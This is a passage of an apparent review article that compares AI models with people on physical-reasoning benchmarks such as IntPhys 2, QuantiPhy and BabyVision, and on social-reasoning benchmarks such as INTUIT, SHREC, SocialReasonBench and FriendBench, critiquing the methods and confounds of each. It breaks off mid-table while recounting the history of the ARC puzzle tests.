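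The models were inconsistent, and some often scored the impossible event as less surprising than the possible one. A model that predicts the pen will stay in the bottomless cup may have learned that cups hold things, or it may have failed to detect the hole or retain that information. Weihs and Kembhavi compare the models with infants in psychologists' experiments but give no human score for the same clips, so the gap between humans and models on InfLevel can't be calculated in percentage points. Later models did better on parts of the test. Bordes and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Garrido and colleagues in which models did well on one InfLevel task but were close to chance on others.

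IntPhys 2, by Bordes and colleagues, provides a human baseline. Its clips test the understanding that objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along unbroken paths and don't pass through each other. Something is always out of view for part of the clip, sometimes because the camera moves. For example, the camera might turn away from an object and then back to an empty spot. A model that accepts this clip as possible may have failed to detect the object, may not have retained information about it while the camera pointed elsewhere, or may not have learned that objects persist. The score alone doesn't show which of these failures occurred.

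On the main set of 1,012 clips, where guessing would give 50%, the majority vote of three raters was right 96.4% of the time. The best model, V-JEPA 2 from Meta, got 57.5%, and the best language-based model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 55.6%.

Even these scores somewhat overstate the models' performance, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. Random guessing would be expected to score between 52% and 53% in the best of twelve runs, so GPT-4o's 53.8% and Qwen-VL 2.5's 52.3% are hard to distinguish from chance. On the held-out clips, which each model attempted only once, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 56.1%, both far below the human score of 92%.

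When the camera was fixed, people made no mistakes about whether hidden objects still existed. When the camera moved, they were right only 90% of the time about changes to an object, a task that requires remembering the object's exact appearance as the view changes.

### Estimating size and speed

*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses numerical estimates, which, unlike yes-or-no answers, show how wrong an answer is. For each item, the test taker watches a video two or three seconds long, is given one measurement and estimates another. For example, they might be told the width of a pool ball and have to estimate the ball's speed.

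The calculation is simple if the test taker can measure the picture. If the ball is 5.7 cm wide and covers 19 pixels, each pixel stands for 0.3 cm, so a ball that moves 400 pixels in a second is travelling at 120 cm per second. Objects that move toward or away from the camera change size on the screen, so the test also provides depth information for those items.

QuantiPhy compares an answer's error with ten limits, ranging from 90% of the true value down to 5%, and gives 10 points for each limit the error stays within. In the pool example, an answer of 0.9 metres per second is 25% too low, so it stays within seven limits and scores 70. Low guesses tend to score higher than high guesses that are off by the same factor. For example, half the true speed scores 40 and double the true speed scores 0.

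People averaged 55.6, about the score for being wrong by around 40% every time. ChatGPT-5.1 scored 53.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro 49.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 22.8. On objects that moved in depth, ChatGPT-5.1 scored slightly higher than people, 58.3 to 57.9, when given a speed or an acceleration. The human baseline is a modest target, though, because people judged by eye, while a model with access to every frame could in principle measure the pixels and calculate the answer almost exactly.

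Li and colleagues then tested whether the models were measuring anything. On 161 items, they removed the video and left the text. They also kept the video but multiplied the known measurement by factors from 0.001 to 700. A model that used this measurement would scale its answer to match.

| Model | Normal test | No video | Altered measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 |
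| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models guess from prior knowledge of typical sizes and speeds. The "no video" column only partly supports this. A score of 39 without the video is high, but ChatGPT-5.1 scored 17 points lower without it, so it was using some information from the video. ChatGPT-5 scored higher without the video, which suggests that it had trouble processing the video and that its low score with the video understates its prior knowledge.

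The altered measurements are stronger evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well* (2026) describes an item in which researchers told a model that the car in a video was 6,000 metres long and asked for its width. Cars are about 40% as wide as they are long, so a consistent answer would be around 2,400 metres. Models mostly gave widths close to a real car's. The video had not changed, so the models failed to follow the premise. But it could also be reasonable to treat the stated length as a typing error, and the study gives no human results for the altered items, on which people might score lower too.

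### Tracing lines and counting blocks

Physical reasoning from video depends on more basic visual skills, such as following a moving object or telling which of two edges is in front. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) tests these skills with 388 picture puzzles that need little language. In one, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the test taker has to match each object to its bin. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview matched the newspaper correctly but swapped the other two. It had interpreted the question correctly, so it most likely switched lines at a crossing.

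Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%, while Gemini-3-Pro-Preview scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%. The difference was largest for counting the blocks in a three-dimensional pile where some were hidden. Adults were always right on this task, and the best model scored 20.5%.

The evidence comparing models with children is weaker. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children from one school. Three-year-olds got about 40%, six-year-olds about 65% and twelve-year-olds about 88%, according to The Decoder's reading of the results chart in *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, even though Chen and colleagues write that three-year-olds can solve such tasks effortlessly. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview got about 45%, a lead over the three-year-olds of one puzzle out of 20. The evidence that it trailed six-year-olds is stronger,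 but still imprecise.

### How far the gaps have closed

BabyVision scores rose quickly during 2026. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July, it reported scores of 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for K3 (Kimi, 2026). All three models could write and run Python programs during the test, unlike the adults and models in the original study.

| Benchmark | People | Best model in the comparison | Date of test | Gap |
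|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physion | 71% | Vision models, up to about 65% | 2021 | At least 6 points |
| IntPhys 2 | 96.4% | V-JEPA 2, 57.5% | 2025 | 38.9 points |
| QuantiPhy | 55.6 | ChatGPT-5.1, 53.1 | Late 2025 | 2.5 points |
| BabyVision | 94.1% | Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, 49.7% | January 2026 | 44.4 points |
| BabyVision, with Python for the model | 94.1% | Claude Fable 5, 90.5% | July 2026 | 3.6 points |

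The remaining BabyVision gap is small enough that it may be due to chance. With 388 puzzles, Claude Fable 5's score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the adults' individual scores had a standard deviation of 5 points (a guess), the standard error of the gap would be about 2 points, and the gap could be anywhere from zero to 7 points. Kimi's table also predates GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

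Part of the improvement could come from training on similar puzzles. Chen and colleagues published the items in January, and many resemble exercises in children's books, which a developer could easily generate in large numbers. Several BabyVision researchers also work at Moonshot AI, although its model came last of the three.

The other rows describe models that are at least a year old, so they can't show that people still lead. The gap on QuantiPhy was so small that a modest improvement would have closed it. It is less clear whether people still lead on IntPhys 2. Its 39-point gap is large, but BabyVision's was even larger six months before Kimi published its table. Late-2026 models can also do well on difficult video questions. GPT-6 Astra beat people by 24 points on Video-Index when it could extract and enlarge frames. Those questions are not specifically about physics, so the result is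 only weak evidence of how the model would do on IntPhys 2.

### Seeing or reasoning

A model that fails because it can't see the scene properly should score higher when given a better description or better tools for looking. That won't help much if the model can't work out what follows. Physion tested this with networks given exact object data, and code offers another way to test it.

Kimi reports that access to Python raised the BabyVision score of an earlier model, K2.6, from 39.8% to 68.5%. With code, a model can crop and enlarge part of a picture, count pixels of one colour or follow a line step by step. BabyVision involves little calculation, so most of the gain probably came from examining the pictures more closely. Code also removed nearly half of K2.6's errors on MathVision, a test of mathematics problems with pictures, where help with calculation is the more obvious benefit. It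 raised the score by less than a point on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge-heavy MMMU.

The gain shows that K2.6 had understood many of the puzzles it got wrong without code, but not that its own vision had improved. A program can follow a line through a tangle pixel by pixel, without keeping track of it as a person does. Whether that counts as closing the gap depends on the purpose. It is good enough for inspecting photographs with no time limit, but a robot that has to catch a falling glass may have no time to write a program.

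Results from QuantiPhy also suggest that the models of 2025 had trouble measuring pictures. Li and colleagues led the models through the calculation, asking first for the known object's size or speed in pixels, then for the scale, then for the target in pixels and finally for the answer. This should have helped models that could measure well but didn't know the method, yet only three of the 21 improved, and ChatGPT-5.1's score fell from 56.1 to 27.7. Li and colleagues think the models got the early measurements wrong and carried the errors forward. A model that guesses the speed directly avoids those errors, so its higher score doesn't mean it understood the scene better.

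Overall, the evidence suggests that the models' errors come more from perception than from reasoning, at least for still pictures. The main exception is QuantiPhy's test with altered measurements, where the models were given a number in plain text and mostly didn't use it, a failure that better perception would not fix.

### Rival explanations

When Bordes and colleagues tested Gemini, its interface took only one frame from each second of video, too few to capture some events. An object could vanish and reappear between frames, and a ball rolling at one metre per second would move a metre. Judging speed takes at least two frames, although one is enough to judge size and position.

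Bordes and colleagues tested whether missing frames explained the low scores on IntPhys 2. They stretched the clips or changed the sampling so that the models received 10, 30, 60 or 120 frames, up to the number each could accept. Most models got worse with more frames, so missing frames can't be the main reason for the low scores. Long inputs may have distracted the models, or the models may have failed to connect what they saw in one frame with the next.

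**Weak image encoders.** An image encoder is the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers for the rest of the model to work with. If the encoder loses the exact curve of an edge, later reasoning can't recover it. In Physion, vision models whose encoders were first trained to classify ordinary photographs did better than models trained only on Physion's own videos, even though the photographs taught them nothing directly about motion. This suggests better encoders help with physical prediction.

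Chen and colleagues have a more specific explanation, which they call the verbalization bottleneck. They think models compress a picture into something like a verbal description and lose whatever is hard to put into words. On a puzzle about a missing piece, for example, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview described the options as having a "shoulder" or a narrow "neck" and chose the wrong shape, whereas a person would compare the outlines directly.

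Models that answer by drawing also did poorly, which suggests that words are not the whole problem. Chen and colleagues tested three image generators on 280 of the puzzles. The best, NanoBanana-Pro, solved 18.3%, and none of the three solved a single maze. These percentages are not comparable with the main results, because the models and the scoring method were different. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect how it processed the picture, and the encoder could have lost the detail before any words were involved. Python would help in that case too, because enlarging part of a picture gives the encoder more pixels for that part.

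Making models larger helped only a little. Within one family of open models, the 235-billion-parameter version scored 22.2% on BabyVision, and the 4-billion-parameter version scored 14.6%.

Humans may lead on these tests because they push, drop and lift things, while most models learn from text, pictures and videos that other people made. Some properties are hard to learn by watching. For example, a heavy ball and a light one can look identical until something hits them. But interaction can't be necessary for everything in these tests. V-JEPA, an earlier version of V-JEPA 2, learned from ordinary videos without moving anything, and it scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys benchmark. Infants of four and a half months can't do much with objects either. None of these benchmarks compared models that differed only in how much they had interacted with the world, so this explanation remains mostly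 untested.

Physion provides the clearest support for the explanation that models lack an internal simulation, because the predictions of its vision models added nothing to what the models had already seen. Models' failures on hidden blocks in BabyVision also fit this explanation. On one puzzle about a structure seen from the side, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview reasoned about the height of each column in words and chose an impossible view. It did better on viewpoint puzzles in general (66.7%) than on counting blocks, perhaps because it could sometimes use geometric rules instead of a mental picture.

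Neural networks can learn to simulate, though, as Physion showed with networks given exact object data. The vision models lacked a simulation that worked from ordinary video. This explanation is therefore hard to separate from the one about encoders, since a simulator that starts from a wrong description of the scene will make wrong predictions even if its physics is perfect.

### Do models trained to predict video do better?

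Bordes and colleagues tested models that learn by predicting parts of a video and models built around language on both the original IntPhys and the new benchmark. The video-prediction models would seem better placed to learn physics, and several of them were far ahead on the original, which has simple scenes.

| Model | Type | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Video prediction | 98.3% | 53.8% |
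| V-JEPA 2 | Video prediction | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | Video prediction | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Video prediction | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language-based | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Language-based | 55.8% | 52.3% |

VideoMAEv2 learns by filling in the missing pixels of a video, but it scored low on the original benchmark, so learning to predict video isn't enough by itself. V-JEPA also fills in missing parts, but it predicts an abstract summary of them, so it doesn't have to reproduce details such as leaves and shadows. This may have helped it learn how objects behave. Cosmos is built to generate images and still got 85%, so abstract prediction can't be the only way to do well on simple scenes.

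On IntPhys 2 the advantage nearly disappeared. V-JEPA 2 scored 2 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a gap too small to mean much when both scores are the best of many runs. Bordes and colleagues also tested the video models differently, comparing their surprise scores for two nearly identical clips, whereas people and language-based models judged one clip at a time. When the video models had to classify single clips, they scored even closer to chance.

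Bordes and colleagues suspect that limited memory helps explain why video models trail humans on IntPhys 2. Objects stay out of sight for longer than in earlier benchmarks, and the models typically process a window of only 16 to 32 frames at a time. If an object disappears before the window begins, a model has no basis for expecting it to return. The scenes are also more realistic and the camera often moves, which could also contribute to the gap. V-JEPA 2 did no better when the camera was fixed, however, so camera movement is probably not the main cause. Testing models on the same scenes with objects hidden for less time would show how much of the gap is due to memory.

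## Social reasoning from stories and scenes

Models from 2025 and earlier trailed people by 22 points at noticing a robot's social mistakes, but the best of them trailed by about 3 points on short stories that call for physical and social common sense. By July 2026, the best model was about as accurate as a majority vote of viewers at telling whether two people in a video already knew each other. These results are hard to combine because the tests measure different abilities and many count an answer as correct only if other people agree with it.

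### Reading, seeing and imagining otherwise

Anna puts her keys in a drawer and goes out. While she is away, Ben moves them to a shelf. Where will Anna look when she comes back? To answer, a reader has to recognize that Anna doesn't know what Ben did. This takes theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. But the writer has made the question much easier by mentioning only what matters and saying outright that Anna was away.

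A viewer of a real scene gets no such summary. In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025) used three-second clips that people had rated for features such as how much those on screen were acting jointly. Suppose two people stand at a kitchen counter and one stretches out an arm. The viewer has to judge from posture, gaze and timing whether she is handing the other person a knife or reaching past him for the salt. A model could answer every question about Anna's keys and still misjudge this scene because it missed the glance that shows the two are working together.

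Other tests require predicting how an interaction would have gone if someone had acted differently. *SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses scenes from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game in which the player's choices change the story. In one scene, a negotiator agrees to send away a police helicopter. The question is what would have happened if he had refused. In the game, the helicopter makes the character he is talking to more agitated, but GPT-4o instead chose an answer about the wind from the rotor blades. A model can describe how both characters feel in the clip and still get this wrong, because the answer depends on an event that the clip doesn't show.

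### Written tests of theory of mind

Language models did well early on with written stories. *INTUIT* (Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues) cites three studies from 2024 in which models matched or came close to people at inferring mental states. In one, James Strachan and colleagues gave classic stories about false beliefs and social blunders to models and 1,907 people. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that Strachan's team traced a model's apparent lead over people on one of the tests to a habit of favouring one answer.

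Models also did well at understanding hints, as when someone says "it's cold in here" and wants the window shut. *When AI Reads Between the Lines* describes a study in which GPT-4 outscored every human participant at working out unstated intentions in short dialogues.

In work from 2023 and 2024 cited by Prunty and colleagues, Tomer Ullman, Natalie Shapira and others then changed the stories slightly, and the models' scores fell. For example, the story can stay nearly the same except that Anna watches through the window while Ben moves her keys. She will now look on the shelf, but a model that has learned how such stories usually end will still answer "the drawer". Models train on textbooks and papers that contain the classic stories, so a high score on these stories may show little more than familiarity.

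Those failures are two or three years old, so we can't infer from them how current models would do. The closest recent evidence is SimpleBench, where the best models of September 2026 scored about as well as people. Only some of its questions are social, so a model could score well overall and still be weak on those.

### INTUIT

Prunty and colleagues designed INTUIT to avoid familiar stories and uncontrolled changes. Experts wrote 24 story templates without help from a language model, and a program filled in names, places and objects to produce 5,760 items. Each story has a control version and a version that requires an inference. In one story, a person either puts a glass ornament down gently or drops it, while the question and four answer choices stay the same. Extra sentences make the inference easier ("the glass ornament was very fragile") or distract from it.

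Harder items combine two inferences, such as whether an ornament breaks, given how it lands, and whether someone gets upset, which may also depend on how much it was worth. The four answers cover every combination of broken or intact and upset or indifferent.

The study compared 147 people with four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. Guessing would score 25%. Prunty and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results, and summing its estimates gives the following accuracies for stories without extra sentences.

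| Test taker | One inference | Two inferences at once |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75% | 53% |
| o3-mini | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 40% |

People outscored every model on the simpler stories, but not on the harder ones. Prunty and colleagues suspect that the written format lowered people's scores, since the answer could depend on whether someone was "watching" or "looking away", and a tired reader can easily miss a phrase like that. People might do better with the same events on video, while models would probably do worse.

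The smaller models did especially poorly when only the second of the two inferences applied, with accuracy between 30% and 37%, compared with 64% for people. They may have relied on which events usually go together, and so inferred from someone being upset that something had broken.

Results also varied with the question's topic. Compared with people, the models lost a further 10 to 28 points on stories that required inferring someone's intentions and gained 7 to 15 points on stories about feelings. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that stories usually give conventional signs of feelings, such as a loss or a gift, while a character's intention may depend on details found only in that story.

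Some of the models' mistakes may have had causes other than faulty reasoning. Each story came with simple questions about background knowledge, such as which of several objects are fragile, and GPT-4o answered only 59% correctly. Prunty and colleagues assumed these questions were too easy for adults and did not test people on them. Adding spelling errors to the stories also lowered GPT-4o's score by about 6 points, again with no human score for comparison.

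### The Johns Hopkins study

Garcia and colleagues in Leyla Isik's group at Johns Hopkins University tested how well AI models capture what people see in a social scene. They used 250 clips of everyday actions. At least ten people had rated each clip on eight features, from how large the space was to how pleasant the interaction seemed. Four other people had watched the clips in a brain scanner. For the new study, 150 people wrote one-sentence captions for the clips so that language models, which can't take in video, could work from them.

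The researchers tested 348 image models, 8 video models and about two dozen language models. Most of these can't answer questions, so nobody asked them any. The method had four steps:

1. Give the model a clip, or its captions, and record the numbers that the model computes internally. Image models received seven still frames from each clip.
2. On 200 of the clips, find the weighted sum of these numbers that best predicts people's average rating.
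3. Use the same weights to predict the ratings of the other 50 clips.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

The study measured whether a simple formula could recover people's ratings from a model's internal numbers. The standard for comparison was how well the raters agreed with one another. A low score means that the information is missing or that the model stores it in a form the formula can't use. News reports made this sound more like a contest. Neuroscience News' *AI Still Falls Short in Understanding Human Social Interactions* lists as a key fact that people outperformed the models at describing the clips, and Popular Science's *AI still can't beat humans at reading social cues* reports that the researchers put similar questions to the models.

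The table compares the image model and the language model with the highest average scores, CLIP ViT-L/14 and paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2.

| What people rated | Image model, from frames | Language model, from captions |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the space | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Distance between the people | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Whether they face each other | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Whether the action involves an object | 0.54 | 0.58 |
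| Whether they are communicating | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Whether they are acting jointly | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| How pleasant the scene is | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How intense the scene is | 0.39 | 0.68 |

The image model was good at predicting whether two people faced each other but poor at predicting whether they were doing something together. A correlation of 0.32 means that its predictions explain only about a tenth of the variation in people's ratings. Similarly, across all the models, image models came first on the three features describing the scene's layout, and language models came first on the five concerning actions and feelings. Most language models still fell short of the agreement between raters.

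The language models' lead is less impressive than it looks, because a person had already watched each clip and written a caption picking out what mattered, following an instruction to describe "the actions and interactions of the people". For most of the ratings, scrambling the word order of the captions made no significant difference, so the models were mainly using which words appeared. If a caption contains "talking", a model doesn't need much social understanding to predict a high rating for communication.

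The models ranked differently when they were used to predict brain recordings. Video models predicted activity better than image models in several areas that respond to motion, bodies and social interaction, and language models were not the best in any area. Among the 30 models that did best overall, the highest correlation was 0.59 in an area that responds to places and 0.55 in one that responds to faces, but only 0.30 in the two areas most closely tied to social interaction. Recordings from some areas are noisier than others, so these figures are not strictly comparable. Garcia and colleagues plotted each area's reliability alongside the scores, but still found the models strikingly weak in the areas concerned with moving, social scenes. A set of hand-made features from an earlier study reached 0.29 in one of the two social areas, about the same as the best networks.

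### Why the vision models fell short

According to Neuroscience News, the researchers think the models fall short because neural networks were inspired by the part of the brain that processes still images, while a different part processes moving social scenes. The paper puts more weight on training. Models learn from datasets and tasks that don't require them to represent who is doing what to whom, or how that changes over time.

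The results only partly support the explanation based on still images. Video models predicted brain activity better than image models did, but they were no better at predicting whether people were acting jointly, which should depend heavily on movement. Two very different designs of image model also did about equally well. The comparison between video and image models is weak because it included only 8 video models. Popular Science adds that most of the models were openly available, that some were several years old, and that the study left out the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The study therefore provides little evidence about the leading models of 2025, and even less about those of 2026.

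A later experiment makes training the more likely cause. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, showed people three of the clips at a time and asked which was the odd one out. They used 49,484 choices from 245 people to estimate how similar people found each pair of clips. They then adjusted less than 2% of the parameters of several vision models so that clips people found similar would also have similar representations in the models.

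They tested the models on 50 clips not used in this training. The score is the share of the variation in people's similarity judgments that a model explains. Because the judgments are noisy, any model could be expected to explain at most about 21%.

| Model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1, before the extra training | 5.8% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, trained to match the captions | 12.3% |
| Best language model, from captions | 13.4% |
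| V-JEPA 2.1, trained on people's choices | 16.5% |
| Highest expected score | 21.3% |

A small amount of extra training brought V-JEPA 2.1, Meta's successor to V-JEPA 2, more than three quarters of the way to the limit without changing its basic design. This suggests that a design unsuited to moving scenes was not the main obstacle. Training on the captions alone helped less, so the model also learned something that the captions lacked. After training on people's choices, the models attended more to faces, gaze and interacting bodies and less to the background.

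The test set was small, so the exact ranking could change with other clips. The participants came from a single university research platform and had an average age of 19.5, so the model may partly have learned how American students sort videos. But it also generalized to a separate set of abstract animations, so it had learned more than which kinds of real-life scenes belong together.

### Spotting a robot's social mistakes

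In *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 403 videos of people talking with Jibo, a small tabletop robot, in homes, student dormitories and other settings. In one video, the robot asks whether the person is ready, the person leaves the room, and the robot carries on with face recognition anyway. Three trained students marked where the robot behaved well or badly, and noted why and what it should have done instead.

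Lee and colleagues turned more than 10,000 of these notes into eight tasks and tested 18 models. The newest was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so every gap in the table reflects models from 2025 or earlier.

| Task | People | Best model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the robot make a social error? | 77% | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 55% | 22 |
| Was this an error, good behaviour or neither? | 57% | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 32% | 25 |
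| Which remark came before this one? | 77% | GPT-4o, 66% | 11 |
| Which remark came after it? | 87% | GPT-4o, 69% | 18 |
| Why was this an error? | 63% | GPT-4o, 55% | 8 |
| What should the robot have done? | 54% | GPT-4o, 48% | 6 |
| Which social skills were involved? | 24% | GPT-4o, 4% | 20 |
| Was more than one skill involved? | 57% | InternVL2, 67% | −10 |

The model's lead in the last row may not be real. The paper also reports an F1 score of 0.75 for people on that task, averaged over the two possible answers. With 57% accuracy on a yes-or-no question, that average can't be higher than 0.57, so at least one of the human figures must be wrong. People scored only 24% on naming the skills because an answer counted only if it listed exactly the right ones out of seven. When one correct skill was enough, GPT-4o scored 82% and people 76%.

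Models that accept images received 15 still frames and a transcript. The frames barely helped. GPT-4o did about as well from the transcript alone when choosing the remark that came before or after. Still frames can miss a short pause or a quick glance, which often shows that a conversation is going wrong, so a model that could follow the full video and sound might do better.

Showing GPT-4o a few solved examples raised its score from 39% to 55% on explaining errors and from 39% to 48% on correcting them. Lee and colleagues suggest that the examples made clear what the students counted as an error. If so, part of the gap on these two tasks came from not knowing those students' standards, which a person from a different background might not know either. On detecting errors, however, examples lowered GPT-4o's score from 50% to 40%.

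### Causes and alternatives

In most recordings of real life, nobody can check what would have happened if someone had acted differently. In the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, researchers can check because players have recorded the story's other branches. Huang and colleagues used AI agents to find suitable scenes and write questions about them, then checked the results by hand. The final set has 532 questions with six options each, so guessing would score about 17%. To stop models from relying on what they had read about the game, the researchers replaced the characters' names with labels such as "Agent Alpha".

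The table groups the questions in the way that Huang and colleagues did for their main comparison.

| Test taker | Intentions, behaviour and feelings (272 questions) | Causes and alternatives (145 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.8% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.3% | 53.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.4% | 57.9% |

Six of the eight models did significantly worse on causes and alternatives, and Huang and colleagues conclude that models are weak at this deeper reasoning. That conclusion fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet well, but both are from 2024. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model in the study, scored only 5 points lower on these questions, which could be chance. It trailed people by 18 points on intentions, behaviour and feelings and 19 points on causes and alternatives, so it was not especially weak at imagining other outcomes.

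The older models also had less information, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received 32 silent frames while Gemini 3 Pro received the video with sound. When the researchers muted the videos, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by about 6 points overall, with the largest losses on questions about causes and emotions. Missing sound may therefore explain some of the older models' trouble with causes, although GPT-4o, without sound, outscored Gemini 3 Pro on emotions.

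Sampled frames can also miss on-screen messages. The game briefly displays a notice when a relationship between characters improves or worsens. In a typical 85-second clip, 32 frames are nearly three seconds apart, long enough for a notice to appear and disappear between them. The answers to 41% of the relationship questions come from what the screen shows. On relationship questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83%, close to people's 89%, while GPT-4o scored 55%. Some of these questions may test whether a model saw the notice more than whether it understood the relationship.

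The human scores come from five of the researchers, one of whom had played the game. They skipped questions whose solutions they had seen while checking the set, but they knew what kind of test it was. On 50 questions that all five answered, their individual scores ranged from 80% to 96%. The gap might be somewhat smaller if the models were compared with ordinary players or with people who had never heard of the game. However, Gemini models wrote the questions, which could have favoured Gemini 3 Pro and made the gap look smaller than it is.

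Huang and colleagues published these results in August 2026, but Gemini 3 Pro dates from late 2025. The gap on BabyVision's picture puzzles nearly closed during 2026, and the social gap may have shrunk too. Nobody has shown that people still lead GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 on these scenes.

### Agreeing with people and being right

Many social questions have no factual answer, unlike a question about where a ball lands. In the Johns Hopkins study, the correct rating for how pleasant a scene is was the average of people's ratings, so the best a model could do was agree with people, not beat them. In SHREC, three students decided what counted as an error, and they disagreed on about 9% of the segments that more than one of them had marked.

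The moral questions in SocialReasonBench test the ability to predict a popular choice rather than to find the right thing to do, because the correct answer is the option that most players of the game chose. A thoughtful minority answer would get no credit. People scored 86% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%, a difference of four answers on only 21 questions.

Even the helicopter question, which has a recorded answer, depends on what the game's writers decided. GPT-4o's answer was reasonable for a real helicopter, which would produce a dangerous wind if it hovered over a roof. The answer was wrong because GPT-4o had instructions to ignore outside knowledge.

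Agreement still has value as a standard. If nearly everyone finds a robot's remark rude, the remark is rude for most practical purposes, and a robot that can't predict this reaction lacks a useful social skill. But agreement is worth measuring only where people agree, and Ying and colleagues found that people often reject the official answers to social tests. When a question divides people, a "human advantage" may show only that the test taker shares the views of whoever wrote the answer key.

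Predicting how a particular person will react is harder still. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models the profiles of human participants and had the models rate short videos for emotional impact, drama and novelty. Across 673 pairs of human and simulated ratings, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni showed limited agreement with people. The models' ratings were lower on average than people's and clustered around the middle of the scale. They would therefore be poor substitutes for a human audience, even though such ratings have no objectively correct answer.

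FriendBench tests social judgment with a question that has a factual answer. Girard and colleagues used 96 recordings of two people playing an ice-breaker game with questions like whether they would rather fly or be invisible. Half of the pairs already knew each other, and half had just met. Test takers got 20 seconds of the conversation as a transcript, as sound, or as video with sound, and had to decide whether the two were strangers. Every pair played the same game, so test takers couldn't tell from the topic. About 90 people took part in each version, along with 26 models from seven companies.

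| What the test taker received | Average person | Majority vote of people | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Sound | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% |

Guessing would score 50%, so neither people nor models could tell much from the words alone. With video, the majority vote scored 5 points higher than the best model, and the average person scored 6 points lower than that model. With only 96 pairs, a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance. The top model scores are also slightly inflated, because each is the highest of 26. Most of the models did little better than guessing, and the only ones clearly above chance were from Google.

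The best model and the majority vote reached similar scores in different ways. With video, the model correctly identified 92% of the strangers but only 42% of the acquaintances, because it labelled most pairs as strangers. The majority vote was right about 75% of the strangers and 70% of the acquaintances. The model was about as good as the majority vote at telling the two groups apart, scoring 1.12 against 1.16 on a statistic that separates this ability from a preference for one answer.

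Adding video to the audio raised the score of the human majority vote by about 8 points but didn't change the best model's score. Girard and colleagues conclude that the models made good use of voices but not of visible behaviour. This fits the low scores for joint action in the Johns Hopkins study, although that study tested much older models. FriendBench came out in July 2026, before GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and a newer model that makes better use of video could beat the majority vote.

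## Learning an unfamiliar game without instructions

People usually learn an unfamiliar game without instructions by pressing a few keys, watching what moves and guessing at the rules. In March 2026, none of the leading AI models scored above 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests this skill. By September, GPT-6 Astra was finishing nearly all of its games, usually in fewer moves than the people who had solved them. Humans also had large leads on two other tests, AutumnBench and AI GameStore, but the published scores cover only models from 2025.

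### From still puzzles to games

The ARC series began in 2019 with ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of still pictures. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "recolour the largest shape", and applies it to a new grid. People averaged about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Machines struggled because each puzzle had its own rule and only a few examples, so they could not memorise the answers or learn the rule from large amounts of data.

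The winner of the first competition, in 2020, got about 20% with a program that tried combinations of simple hand-written operations. Programs of this kind had the highest scores for the next three years. In 2024 the top competition score reached 53.5%, after entrants began training their neural networks further on the examples in each test puzzle. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, did about as well.

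ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the same format, but each puzzle required combining several rules and took people about 300 seconds. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists o3 at 53% on the old puzzles and 3% on the new ones, and treats any score below 5% as noise. A survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), puts the average person at 76% on the old puzzles and 60% on the new ones. On those figures, the human lead over o3 grew from about 23 points to 57. An NVIDIA team won the 2025 competition with a score of 24%, using a small model it had trained on artificial puzzles.

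In March 2026 the foundation replaced the puzzles with games, and scores fell to almost nothing again.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner | About 20% |
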